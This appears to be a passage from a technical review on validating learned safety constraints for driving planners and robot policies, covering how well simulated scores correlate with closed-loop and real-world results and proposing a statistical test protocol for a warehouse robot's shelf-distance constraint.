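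For constraint learning, the most relevant NAVSIM result is that collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. Nearly all the planners avoided collisions in more than 98% of scenes, so their collision scores differed little. The planner with the best collision score came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving because it drove too cautiously and was penalized for slowness. Similarly, a violation rate close to zero can fail to show that a learned constraint is over-cautious.

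*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds a second step to the open-loop test. The planner has to continue from several places where a car might be after four seconds, some of them off the human's path, using artificial camera views prepared in advance. The places closest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests, without a full simulation, whether the planner can recover from its own errors. Over 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the same measure without the second step. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores, so most of the improvement over that measure came from changing what was scored rather than from adding the second step.

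Even in closed loop, a single safety measure can mislead, because a model can improve on that measure while getting worse on another. Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues trained models of highway drivers on the exiD recordings and let them control all the vehicles for ten seconds (*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*). When a model learned one step at a time, 3.1% of vehicles collided, compared with 0.5% for a version that also practised whole sequences. Adding a collision penalty to their best model reduced its collisions from 0.39% to 0.17%, but increased the time its vehicles spent off the road from 0.6% to 2.3% of frames.

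### Simulated and real robot scores

How well simulation predicts performance on hardware depends on the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compares a robot's navigation of a room with obstacles to its navigation of a virtual copy. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Tuning the settings raised it to 0.844. Because the settings were tuned to increase this correlation, it might be lower for a robot or room not used in the tuning.

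A correlation treats all ranking mistakes of the same kind alike, however much they would cost. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation. For each of $N$ policies, it takes the largest real difference in success among the pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then averages:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

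Suppose three policies succeed on the real robot 80%, 78% and 30% of the time. A simulator that swaps the first two in its ranking has an MMRV of 1.3 percentage points. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of 32 points, and could lead an engineer to choose a much worse policy.

Simulators published in 2026 reached very high correlations with real-world results. For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 against 752 real attempts, with less certain results for opening and closing things. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see, and reports 0.989 over eight policies. Its correlation rose with the number of trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports 0.983 over six policies, each with 90 matched real sessions.

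Such correlations deserve some caution when they are based on few policies. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but for only three policies, and a random ordering of three policies would match the real ranking one time in six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. One remedy is to pool results across tasks, as *H2RBench* (2026) does with 16 method-task pairs. However, pooling can inflate the correlation, because an easy task raises every method's score in both simulation and reality, even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly.

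A high correlation between simulated and real results also doesn't show what the real failure rate is. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, while in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) the simulated scores were slightly too high. If three policies break a rule in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is 1. That simulator would help an engineer choose among the policies but not decide whether any of them is safe to use.

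All these robot studies measured how well policies did the task, so they don't show whether simulated violations predict real ones. Predicting real violations may be harder with simulators that generate video, because a video does not show how hard a gripper is pressing.

### A test protocol for one learned constraint

*ILCL* has the published design closest to a full transfer test of a constraint. It learned 10, 5 and 5 constraints for its three transfer tasks, moved them to 10, 4 and 4 new environments, trained a new policy in each and generated 1,000 test runs. The protocol below extends this design with the checks that were informative in related fields.

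For example, suppose a method has learned in simulation that a wheeled warehouse robot must stay at least half a metre from the shelves. The robot will carry heavier loads than the demonstrator did, so it will brake more slowly.

1. **Set the criteria before training.** A run counts as a violation if the robot comes too close at least once. The share of time steps in violation is worth recording as well, since papers such as *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* use it. The constraint passes if violations stay below 1% of runs in simulation and 5% on the robot, and if policies earn at least 80% of the reward possible under the true rule.
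2. **Learn the constraint five times**, with different random seeds and, if possible, different demonstrations.
3. **Retrain in the source environment.** Freeze each constraint and train three new policies from scratch, for twice as long as the original policy. If these 15 policies do badly, the constraint has failed before anything else has changed.
4. **Move to 12 new environments.** Four change only the task, four only the load and brakes, and four change both. Three policies for each constraint and environment make 180 policies. Run each for 300 episodes from varied starting points, 54,000 in total.
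5. **Train two sets of controls in each environment**, one without a constraint and one under the true rule. If the unconstrained robot hardly ever comes near a shelf, the environment cannot test the constraint and needs replacing. The same is true if the robot cannot do the task under the true rule.
6. **Compare the learned and true constraints directly**, on states from the demonstrator, from random actions and from the new policies. Report separately how many forbidden states the constraint allows and how many permitted states it forbids.
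7. **Test on the robot.** Choose one policy per constraint by a rule set in step 1, instead of picking the best, and run each 12 times with foam shelves. Repeat the same 60 starts in simulation to see whether the violations match.

The number of runs determines what a clean record can show. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result fails to rule out at 95% confidence:

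$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 60 robot runs are therefore just enough to meet the 5% criterion if none contains a violation. A single violation would raise the limit to 7.7%, and the constraint would need more runs to pass.

The same formula applies to constraints and environments, but the samples are much smaller. The 54,000 simulated runs all depend on five learned constraints. Even if all five pass, up to 45% of training runs could produce a bad constraint. Success in all 12 environments is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% in other environments of the same kinds. Bringing the 45% limit below 10% would require 29 constraints, all of which pass. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget would therefore learn more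 by training more constraints and building more environments than by running more episodes with each policy.
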